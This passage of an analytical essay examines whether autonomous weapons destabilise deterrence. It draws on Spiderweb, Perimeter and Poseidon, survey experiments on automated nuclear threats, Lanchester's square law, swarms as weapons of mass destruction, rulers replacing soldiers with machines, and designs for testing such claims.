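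Starchak warned that, in the longer term, Russia might make up for its losses by strengthening other parts of its nuclear forces, with no inspectors to check. That warning became more serious when New START expired in February 2026. Starchak also asked how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility.

Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the raid as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation is becoming less effective at discouraging conventional attacks on nuclear powers. This weakness is different from a vulnerable second strike. A country may be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack and still fail to stop its neighbour from destroying its bombers with conventional weapons, because nobody believes it would start a nuclear war over them.

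#### Would autonomy have changed the attack?

The drones used in Spiderweb were, in effect, remotely operated, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack. By the comparison rule, it shows a risk of cheap, precise, uncrewed weapons that small teams can smuggle close to a target.

Weaver explains how full autonomy could have strengthened the attack. Operators had to space out the launches, but an autonomous swarm could launch 20 drones at once and leave the guards no time to react. It also wouldn't need a data link, so Russia couldn't have stopped it by switching off the local phone network. Software could fly fixed-wing drones, which are hard for people to control but use far less energy, so they could be launched from perhaps 50 km away. If guards had to search for trucks within 50 km of a base instead of 5 km, the area to cover would grow a hundredfold, from about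 79 km² to about 7,850 km². Weaver estimates that the electronics would cost only about $200 per drone.

These advantages are substantial, and would matter more in a second attack, after the defender had learned to cut the phone network. They apply mainly to targets in known places. Starchak mentions submarines in port and missile systems with public coordinates, though a small drone that can burn an aircraft may do little to a missile in a hardened silo. Simple measures such as solid shelters would have hindered both piloted and autonomous drones, but Russia had left the bombers in the open.

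### Speed and delegated launch authority

A very fast conventional war could weaken deterrence even if no nuclear weapons are hit. If leaders fear that drones and missiles will kill them or cut their communications within minutes, they may authorize certain officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons without further approval, which is called pre-delegation. This makes retaliation more certain, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. If 20 commanders each have a 0.1% chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%.

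Pre-delegation is much older than AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. In most accounts, then, a person still made the final decision, although experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

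Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that faster conventional fighting would push states much further in this direction. Their nuclear plans already allow for sudden defeats and short deadlines, and losing a conventional battle quickly doesn't by itself destroy a country's missiles. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. AI might even give them more time by recognising a missile launch sooner. But a program that looks for nuclear attacks has to learn from simulated ones, and its operators may trust it too much.

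These objections are fairly persuasive for a country whose missiles and leaders can survive an attack, but less so for one whose government could lose contact with its forces in the first hour.

### Do confident states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz's thesis is that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from an automatic launch system that might malfunction, but one that fears a disarming attack may accept that risk to make its threat credible. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States, which declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

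If this is right, conventional autonomous weapons could indirectly make the country that builds them less safe. Drones that threatened a rival's launchers would lower the rival's confidence that it could retaliate, and it might respond by automating part of its nuclear command. This could happen even if the drones worked exactly as intended.

The thesis may be hard to test. If we infer a state's confidence from the risks it takes, no evidence could count against it. We would need a separate measure of confidence, such as the number of warheads likely to survive an attack, but a government's fears may not match that number. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, and it may have worried more about losing its leaders than its missiles.

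#### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a large nuclear warhead. In theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years. When Horowitz wrote, people still disputed whether it existed. *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia* dates its first successful test to October 2025. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* reports that one submarine in service, the *Belgorod*, can carry Poseidon. It adds that Russia launched a second, the *Khabarovsk*, in November 2025 and aims to commission it by the end of 2026. Grey Dynamics doubts that Poseidon is as fast and as hard to intercept as Russia claims.

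Poseidon probably isn't an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If people choose the city or port before launch and software only steers, it is a guided munition that travels for a long time. A ballistic missile also has no crew and can't be recalled, but it arrives within about half an hour. A Poseidon on patrol could be out of contact when a crisis ended, or could break down off a foreign coast with a nuclear warhead on board.

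Uncrewed carriers could also make deterrence more stable. Horowitz points out that a country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months, and it would then have less reason to fire early. But Horowitz expects most countries to avoid such carriers if they would mean less control. In 2016, when the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Russian sources, by contrast, have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

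Russia's interest fits the confidence thesis. It has weaker conventional forces than the United States, and Kristensen and colleagues write that its leaders have long believed American missile defences could one day undermine Russian retaliation. An underwater drone such as Poseidon would avoid those defences. But a second explanation from Horowitz, that autocratic rulers distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that can't disobey, fits equally well. Russia is both autocratic and worried about its deterrent, so Poseidon alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

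### Are automated nuclear threats more credible?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others into giving way. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear power is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That danger wouldn't affect a computer's decision unless someone had programmed the computer to account for it, so automating the decision could show resolve in the same way as setting a ship to fire automatically.

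In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the invading forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

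| | First public sample (800 people, 2023) | Members of Parliament (117, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher if automated | About 39% either way |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher | No significant difference |

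A second public sample of about 1,060 people read a milder version, which omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They also found the automated threat more credible. They were less willing to defy it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Oddly, the members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference in willingness was ten or eleven people out of 117, and each of them read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. There is therefore good evidence that automation makes a threat more credible to the public, but weak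 evidence that it does so for the politicians who would help to decide.

These experiments concern nuclear launch systems, so an automated conventional threat may not have the same effect. But they complicate the thesis about confidence. In the scenario, Russia is using its arsenal to keep what it has seized rather than to protect a fragile deterrent, and automation seems to help. If so, even a state that is sure of its second strike could have a reason to automate. Russia, unlike the other four large nuclear powers, has made no public commitment to human control.

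In the experiments' scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government might have to guess, much as a navy might have to guess whether an opposing ship will fire automatically.

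## Do they spread easily, and let a few people use force that once needed many?

Very few countries could build a Poseidon or hunt submarines with drones. But a small drone's autonomy comes mostly from software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Altmann and Sauer conclude that if one leading country deploys autonomous weapons, other countries will very likely follow, and armed groups might too. Such software could also let a handful of people direct an attack that would once have required an army.

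### Copied software and commercial parts

A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs ore, centrifuges and high-speed fuses, and other governments can watch for people buying them. An autonomous drone needs a camera, a small computer, motors and software, and companies already make most of these for civilian customers. Altmann and Sauer note that lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had dropped in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. The software is harder to develop, but a rival can steal it over a computer network. Altmann and Sauer therefore expected that any country already developing remotely operated armed drones could also make autonomous weapons of some military use. By their count, the number of such countries rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

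In 2017, Altmann and Sauer distinguished good autonomous weapons from crude ones. A professional army wants weapons that are reliable, comply with the law of war and can fight a modern opponent, which take years to develop. A drone that attacks whatever fits a simple pattern is much easier to make, so the technical barrier is lowest for users who care least about whom they hit. Altmann and Sauer thought less advanced states, and perhaps armed groups, could already make such a drone. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by then.

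Bogosian doubts that military software spreads so easily. Syrian insurgents didn't run the US Army's command software, and armed groups rarely pirate foreign military software, partly because it often works only with special military hardware. This is a good argument about American systems but a weaker one about the drones in Ukraine, which run on commercial computers that Russia gets through grey-market dealers despite sanctions.

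### What armies are actually building

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed vehicles and aircraft a year. Pilots still control most of them, but that may change because the parts needed for autonomy have other uses. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module and 15% of drones arrive. Each arrival then costs about $3,300. With the module, a drone costs $800, but if 75% arrive, each arrival costs only about $1,070. An army therefore has good reason to put a computer in every drone, even if it wants a pilot to choose every target. If a drone already has a computer and camera,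 the army may need only new software to let it choose its own targets.

The United States has had more trouble fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers than developing their software. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Ukraine now makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring about 50,000.

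China has the opposite advantage. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small commercial drones, and American-made drones often contain Chinese parts. Steckler writes that the United States needs alternatives to these parts before it can mass-produce autonomous drones, and that none exist yet. This dependence is a choke point, which Altmann and Sauer thought autonomous weapons mostly lacked, but it gives leverage to China rather than to an international inspector. The Chinese military is also developing swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate their attacks, though public reports may exaggerate how well they work.

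Good autonomy is still hard to build. The best recognition models that fit on a small onboard computer perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and adding sensors makes a drone heavier and drains its battery. Battlefield training data is also scarce. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and nobody has a similar data set for battlefields. Enemies also try to fool the software, and US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Swarming is especially immature. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a company that would profit from enthusiasm about swarming, called the state of the technology "overstated".

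Altmann and Sauer were therefore right that the parts spread easily, and probably right about crude weapons too, but a country can't copy factories or trained units the way it copies code. Steckler draws on Horowitz's theory that new military technology spreads slowly when armies have to reorganise to use it. As an example of how slowly armies can change, Steckler notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

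### Is there an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer think arms races are most destabilising when a new technology promises a clear advantage and neither side knows how far the other has progressed. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except against threats too fast for people to handle, such as cyberattacks. But he added that the country "might be going up against a competitor who is more willing to delegate", and would then have to decide how to compete. A rival government can reason the same way. Both might give up human control even if they would prefer to keep it, because neither can see what the other's software does.

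Military writers in the United States still argue this way. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems faster and mass-produce their equipment, American superiority will last for shorter and shorter periods. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in which the Pentagon said it needed the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. China's leaders also believe that whichever military adopts AI better will gain a major advantage. Slow production adds to the pressure to build early, because a country that waits until war begins may not have time to build factories and retrain its forces.

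Much of this competition is a race for cheap drones, which would happen even if a person steered every one. Autonomy adds a race to remove the delay caused by human decisions. The evidence for this second race comes mostly from statements by officials and analysts, since deployed American weapons still appear to leave the choice of target to people.

An arms race also doesn't always make war more likely. Bogosian cites a 1984 paper in which Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito model how an arms build-up can reduce the chance of war by leaving each side able to deter the other. Whether autonomous weapons would do this depends partly on whether they help attackers more than defenders. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.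 But Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that although cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place, swarms can make offensives possible again if armies use them with a clear plan. If Jensen is right, a build-up of these weapons is less likely to reduce the chance of war.

### Lanchester's square law

Armies want large numbers of drones partly because numbers can count for more than quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which each side aims at the other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per minute. Then

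dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Red loses units faster when more green units are shooting, and the same is true of green. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that throughout the battle

rR² − gG² = constant

The strength of a force is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If red is stronger than green at the start, it stays stronger, so only green can be wiped out. Numbers are squared because a bigger force shoots more and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is greater than 3, and half its units survive.

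The 2026 RAND study by Burdette and six colleagues applies the law to aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's main example, a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones in which each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. About 304 drones survive (the square root of the difference in strength), so their side loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

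ScienceBlog describes the advantage as nine enemy aircraft killed for each fighter lost. That can't be true of this battle, because the fighters would then destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own. The figure must mean that each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does, which leads to nine-to-one losses only when the two sides are equal in number. With 300 fighters against 950 drones, the drones initially lose about 2.8 aircraft for every fighter lost (9 × 300 / 950).

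ScienceBlog also writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", although 900 drones would only have tied. The 950 drones would also only tie if each fighter were just over ten times as effective as a drone, instead of nine. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) treats each kill as a matter of chance, and a rough calculation on that basis gives the drones about a 93% chance of winning.

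The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller plane. The RAND team suggests that this is probably about the largest advantage to expect over a sophisticated opponent. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the Valkyrie. Together, the two ratios show when a force of cheaper aircraft also costs less overall.

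| How strength grows with numbers (N) | Drones needed to match 300 fighters | Cost of the drones compared with the fighters |
|---|---|---|
| N² (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| N^1.5 | about 1,300 | 92% |
| N (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |

These costs are only illustrative, because the two ratios come from different pairs of aircraft and nobody has shown that a J-20 is nine times as effective as a Valkyrie.

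The table also shows how much the outcome depends on the square law, which assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches to another as soon as it destroys its target. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds the assumptions that the two sides fight in isolation, receive no reinforcements and stay equally effective throughout. If the aircraft meet one against one, the linear law applies, and 300 fighters with a strength of 2,700 easily beat 950 drones. Between the linear and square laws, the 950 drones win only if strength grows faster than about N^1.91, which is close to the square law's N^2.

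Greater numbers probably help less in real battles than the square law predicts. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat Model* compares Lanchester's equations with a computer simulation in which individual units move and look for each other, and suggests that greater numbers improve a side's loss ratio less than the law predicts. If the drones fired half their shots at decoys, their strength would drop to about 451,000 and they would lose. The RAND team recommends that the US military invest in deception as well as in mass.

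Both forces in the RAND example are autonomous, so it shows the value of cheap aircraft more than that of autonomy. Autonomy matters mainly because it makes large numbers affordable. Like a remotely operated aircraft, an autonomous one needs no ejection seat or life support. It also needs no trained pilot on the ground, and an army can store it for years like a missile. A network could bring the fight closer to the square law by assigning each drone a different target, so that ten don't fire at the same plane.

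If the square law roughly holds, it encourages arms races. A country whose rival triples its fleet has to either triple its own fleet or make each aircraft nine times as effective, and adding aircraft is usually easier.

### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

In a massacre with rifles or piloted drones, the number of people willing to take part limits the number of victims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped make the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit because one person could launch as many as he or she could obtain. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and unconventional weapons, has argued that large, fully autonomous armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could do enormous harm and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

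Aguirre agrees that autonomous weapons could be weapons of mass destruction, and thinks people would be much more likely to use them than existing weapons of mass destruction. Autonomous weapons are safe to transport, hard to detect and don't destroy a city's buildings. They could also select a particular type of person, which might ease the conscience of someone who would hesitate to kill everyone in a city.

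Bogosian commented on Aguirre's post that three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Aguirre replied that the film was meant as a warning, that a full-scale nuclear war hadn't happened either, and that the Turkish Kargu drones were evidence that the technology was fairly easy to develop. The $300 guidance modules and the reports of Russian drones that choose their own targets have since supported Aguirre's view of the technology. But these weapons attack singly or in small groups, and no one is known to have carried out a mass killing with an autonomous swarm.

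They also disagreed about defences. Bogosian argued that small drones have little range, that most people are indoors at any time, and that survivors of the first attacks would quickly warn everyone else. Bogosian also argued that if we imagine better attacking drones, we should imagine better defences too. Aguirre called this highly speculative and doubted that governments would protect every place where people gather. Even if they did, Aguirre argued, people would have to pay for the defences and live with the fear of an attack. Neither had much evidence. The war in Ukraine has since shown that defenders can stop many drones but not all. Ukraine is at war and has had years of practice, so its experience probably shows what a prepared defender can do rather than what would happen in an ordinary city.

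Bogosian argued that making hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines is an industrial task beyond any terrorist group, and that no army would build weapons for mass murder and then lose them. Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, small states that build or buy the weapons are a far greater danger than terrorists. But Aguirre expected manufacturers to export them, as Chinese and Turkish companies already export drones. Aguirre also expected some to reach armed groups, as Syrian weapons reached Hezbollah.

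Bogosian seems right about terrorists, at least for now. Software removes the need for pilots, but if each drone kills at most one person, a group with 200 drones can't kill more than 200 people. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* warns that AI could strengthen armed groups and, in the worst case, introduce new forms of mass destruction, but its example is biological weapons. The industrial objection is now much weaker for states, because two countries build drones by the million.

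Bogosian could still say that a state able to build a million drones can already kill large numbers of people with artillery or bombs. Bogosian made a similar point about drones carrying chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which missiles and bombers can also deliver. By the comparison rule, then, the added risk is that fewer people have to agree to take part in mass murder, which such a state could already commit. Autonomy may also make the killing easier to deny.

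An attacker who uses drones to stay hidden may still start a war, because the victim may identify the attacker or blame a different country. Bogosian found anonymity hard to reconcile with the fear of escalation, since a victim who can't tell who sent the drones can't retaliate at once. In any single attack, each of these dangers does make the other somewhat less likely.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" is also awkward for swarms because their effects depend so much on the number of drones. A single nuclear warhead can destroy a city, whereas one small drone is no worse than a grenade. A government classifying swarms separately would have to decide how many drones make a swarm a weapon of mass destruction, and a rival could stay below that number by storing its drones in smaller groups.

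### Soldiers can refuse, machines may not

A ruler who orders troops to fire on citizens can't be sure the troops will obey. Bogosian notes that soldiers who broke with their governments helped the revolutions that began in Sudan and Armenia in 2018, and that the police and the army made Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, step down in 2019. A government could build autonomous weapons that obey it blindly. Bogosian therefore wants the debate to move from accidents and moral dilemmas to the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power, which Bogosian considers more important and more neglected.

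Obedient machines would help a ruler most when the ruler has lost the confidence of the army. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a ruler needs at least eight of ten army units to carry out an order, and each unit has a 70% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the order succeeds about 38% of the time. If a single team controls machines that can do the work of all ten units, and the team is as likely to obey as any unit, the order succeeds 70% of the time. The ruler can also choose the team's members for their loyalty. But if each unit is 95% likely to obey, the ten units succeed about 99% of the time and the machines add nothing. Real units also watch each other, and one refusal can quickly lead to more, which makes a doubtful army even less dependable than in this example.

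The same machines could help someone overthrow a government. Coup plotters usually have to recruit officers, any of whom might talk. If each member has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 50 members stays secret about 36% of the time, and one with five about 90% of the time. A ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with machines therefore becomes safer from the army but more exposed to the few people who run the software.

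One objection is that soldiers' consciences often fail to protect anyone. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government removed him and sent the army in anyway. A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, although those victims were not the pilots' fellow citizens. Bogosian argues that the people who carried out the worst mass killings of the last century seldom seem to have objected to their orders. Machines would also not rape anyone or kill out of revenge, and Bogosian expects that states using them would murder slightly fewer of their own people.

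This could be right on average and still overlook the dangerous cases. If soldiers would have obeyed anyway, replacing them with machines changes little, except that it removes the cruelty soldiers add on their own initiative. But in the rarer cases where soldiers would have refused, replacing them could determine whether a government falls, and Bogosian's own warning is about those cases.

Another objection is that rulers would still need many people. Even when drones choose their own targets, people have to load, repair and launch them, and those people can refuse or sabotage the work. Drones also can't collect taxes or make striking workers go back to their jobs. For now, this is a strong reason to doubt that a ruler could do without the army, though it will weaken if robots also take over maintenance and transport.

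Using machines against a population might also backfire. Bogosian cites a 2009 study by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, and infers that autonomous weapons would alienate people in the same way. An automated army might leave a ruler with fewer defenders. The crew of an ordinary anti-aircraft gun can pick up rifles and guard the palace against a crowd, which an automatic air-defence system can't do. These arguments apply better to long insurgencies than to a few days of protest in a capital, when a government may only need to clear the streets.

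Bogosian also doubts that making rebellion harder is always bad, since some rebellions lead to something worse than the government they remove. A commenter who agreed with most of the post thought it underestimated the damage that dictators could do. The commenter argued that decent but weak governments couldn't afford many of the weapons and face fewer rebellions anyway. Bogosian conceded that liberal states were less likely to use the weapons for policing, so the gain in stability would go disproportionately to bad regimes. This concession greatly weakens the argument that stability might balance the risk.

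Remotely operated drones already create part of this danger. A ruler could pick a few hundred loyal pilots and keep them far from the crowd, where nobody can plead with them. Autonomy further reduces the number of people needed and removes the last person who sees the target. Surveillance is a separate matter, because software that identifies every protester is useful to a government whether it then sends drones or ordinary police. People often mention the two together, however. According to CNAS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of both AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill.

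Bogosian proposes requiring autonomous weapons to reject any order to target their own country's people. A democracy could adopt this rule, and it might stop a president who suddenly gave such an order. It would do little against a government that controls the programmers and has time to change the software.

Bogosian's ranking of domestic control above accidents is plausible because armies already want to prevent accidents, which kill their own soldiers and lose battles. A ruler who fears the public, however, has strong reason to want weapons in place of soldiers who might refuse orders. But an accident between nuclear powers could kill far more people than most dictatorships do, so the ranking is more convincing for a country with a weak democracy and no nuclear rival than for the United States or China.

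## Can the strategic difference be stated precisely enough to test?

The claim that autonomous weapons are destabilizing is hard to test. If rivals deploy them and stay at peace, critics of the weapons can say the rivals were lucky, and if war breaks out, defenders can blame the dispute that led to it. Horowitz found too little evidence for an empirical assessment of AI in nuclear forces. In the wider debate, people also seldom say what evidence would change their minds.

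A testable claim must have four parts. The first is the comparison weapon, which is what the army would otherwise use. The second is the outcome, such as the outbreak of war, escalation after an incident, the time leaders have to decide, or attacks on the wrong targets. The third is the conditions, such as how far apart the forces are and whether anyone is jamming the radio links. The fourth is the size of the effect, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is smaller than claimed.

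### Three claims that could fail

Each claim below compares an autonomous weapon with a remotely operated drone that has the same airframe, sensors and warhead. Under the comparison rule, a danger that is just as large with the drone doesn't come from autonomy. The effect sizes in the claims are invented, and readers who think smaller effects would matter can lower them. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data.

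| Outcome | Claim | Conditions | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation after an incident | After a false alarm, fighting reaches a crewed ship within 30 minutes at least 20 percentage points more often if software may fire without approval | Two nuclear-armed rivals, each with 20 drones within 10 km of the other's | A randomised wargame in which the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below 20 points |
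| Time to decision | Autonomy at least halves the time from the first shot until half the drones on either side have fired | Equal numbers, working radio links, the same planning software | Field trials in which autonomy leaves more than half the time, across the whole confidence interval |
| Wrong engagements | Ten or more attacks on wrong targets in one day are at least five times as likely | 100 drones with shared software and the same average error rate as the piloted ones, in weather missing from the software's training data | Field trials in which the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies below five |

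The second claim mentions planning software because such software has already sped up decisions that people still make. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that in the war against Iran, the American targeting system Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If only the army with autonomous drones had such a system, a researcher testing the claim would wrongly attribute the system's speed to the drones.

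The third claim is about errors on a bad day rather than an average day because a shared fault can make mass errors more likely without raising the average number of errors, as in the earlier example of 1,000 drones.

A study that finds no significant difference doesn't necessarily refute any of these claims. If the estimated increase in escalation in a wargame is 5 points, with an interval from −15 to +25, the result is consistent with both the first claim and the opposite claim that autonomy makes escalation less likely.

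### Why counting wars won't settle it soon

The most direct test would compare how often war breaks out between rivals that have autonomous weapons and rivals that don't. Suppose, with invented rates, that a pair of rivals without these weapons has a 0.5% chance of war each year, and that the weapons raise this by a quarter, to 0.625%.

Call the two rates λ₀ and λ₁, and suppose we observe n pair-years in each group, where a pair-year is one pair of rivals watched for one year. Wars are rare, so the number of wars in a group varies about as much as a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error of √((λ₀ + λ₁)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, we need the difference to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so

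n = 7.84(λ₀ + λ₁)/(λ₁ − λ₀)²

With these rates, n is 7.84 × 0.01125 / 0.00125², or about 56,000 pair-years in each group. With 100 pairs in each group, collecting that much data would take about 560 years.

| Yearly chance of war with autonomous weapons, against 0.5% without | Pair-years needed in each group | Years, with 100 pairs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | about 56,000 | about 560 |
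| 1% | about 4,700 | 47 |
| 5% | about 210 | about 2 |

Counting wars could therefore refute an extreme claim fairly soon, such as that autonomous weapons make war ten times as likely. But it would provide little evidence for or against a 25% increase in the likelihood of war, which would still be serious.

A real test would be harder than the table suggests. The nine states with nuclear weapons form only 36 pairs, and one large war can involve many pairs at once, so the observations aren't independent. States that expect to fight are also more likely to buy autonomous weapons, which would make the weapons look dangerous even if they had no effect. No state would keep the same software for 47 years, let alone 560. There are also no cases of nuclear war to count, a point Panda and Reddie (2026) make in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* to explain why nuclear strategists rely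 on games.

### Near misses

Dangerous encounters that stop short of war are much more common than wars, so a test that counts them needs less data. Suppose each pair of rivals has one every five years on average, and autonomous weapons again raise the rate by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.25 a year. The formula then gives about 1,400 pair-years in each group, or 14 years with 100 pairs per group.

Scholars already keep databases of international crises and military disputes, but to test the strategic difference they would have to add who or what chose the target in each incident. Governments often hide that or don't know it. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows how hard this can be to establish, even years later. Drones also carry cameras and may patrol more often than crewed aircraft, so recorded incidents could rise just because there are more flights and footage. A fair comparison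 would use incidents per encounter, but no public source counts the uneventful encounters.

Even with better records, a count of near misses could be misleading. Lin-Greenberg's experiments found that officers were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, but less willing to retaliate for losing one. If that holds in real crises, near misses could become more common while wars become rarer. Researchers counting near misses would then wrongly infer that war was becoming more likely, unless they also recorded what each government did next.

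### Wargames and surveys

Warlike states buy more weapons, so a link between weapons and conflict doesn't show that the weapons caused it. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning weapons to players. But to test the strategic difference, they also have to compare autonomous weapons with conventional ones and measure how people respond to each in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues instead compared drones with crewed aircraft, and the four-country experiment described by Peace Research Center Prague measured support for using autonomous weapons.

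The wargame in *Human vs. Machine* comes closer. Its full sample of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president whose carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second move, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they varied whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. China's posture affected the teams' choices, but accuracy and training had no detectable effect.

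Every team had the same weapon, so the game can't show what autonomy adds. It was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of accuracy or training. If each treatment split the 48 teams evenly, with 24 on each side, the game had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to about 67% in the share of teams choosing a given action, but it would usually miss a rise to 45%.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that most of the wargames they reviewed that were presented as analytic had too few control games and had not adequately quantified statistical significance. They also warn that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders don't have.

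Surveys are cheaper, and a few have included real officials. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed only 117 members of Parliament, so each member read every version of the nuclear threat. Research they cite found that such designs reduce standard errors by 20% to 58%, equivalent to having 1.6 to 5.7 times as many respondents. The drawback is that respondents can see what changes between versions.

If there are too few officials to test, members of the public might stand in for them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results in which elites and the public moved in the same direction over 98% of the time, and by a similar amount almost 90% of the time. However, other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and among Schwartz and Horowitz's own respondents, automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the politicians. A survey of the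 public is therefore a reasonable first test of how people react to an autonomous weapon's mistake, but it can't replace testing officials when the crisis involves nuclear weapons.

Surveys can also measure how much an autonomous weapon differs from the weapon it is compared with. If pilots approve whatever the software suggests, a remotely operated drone will make nearly the same mistakes as an autonomous one. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a military target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and were not in combat when they decided.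 But the result gives some reason to expect that a trained operator's approval is more than a formality, and therefore that removing it would make a difference.

### Simulations and field trials

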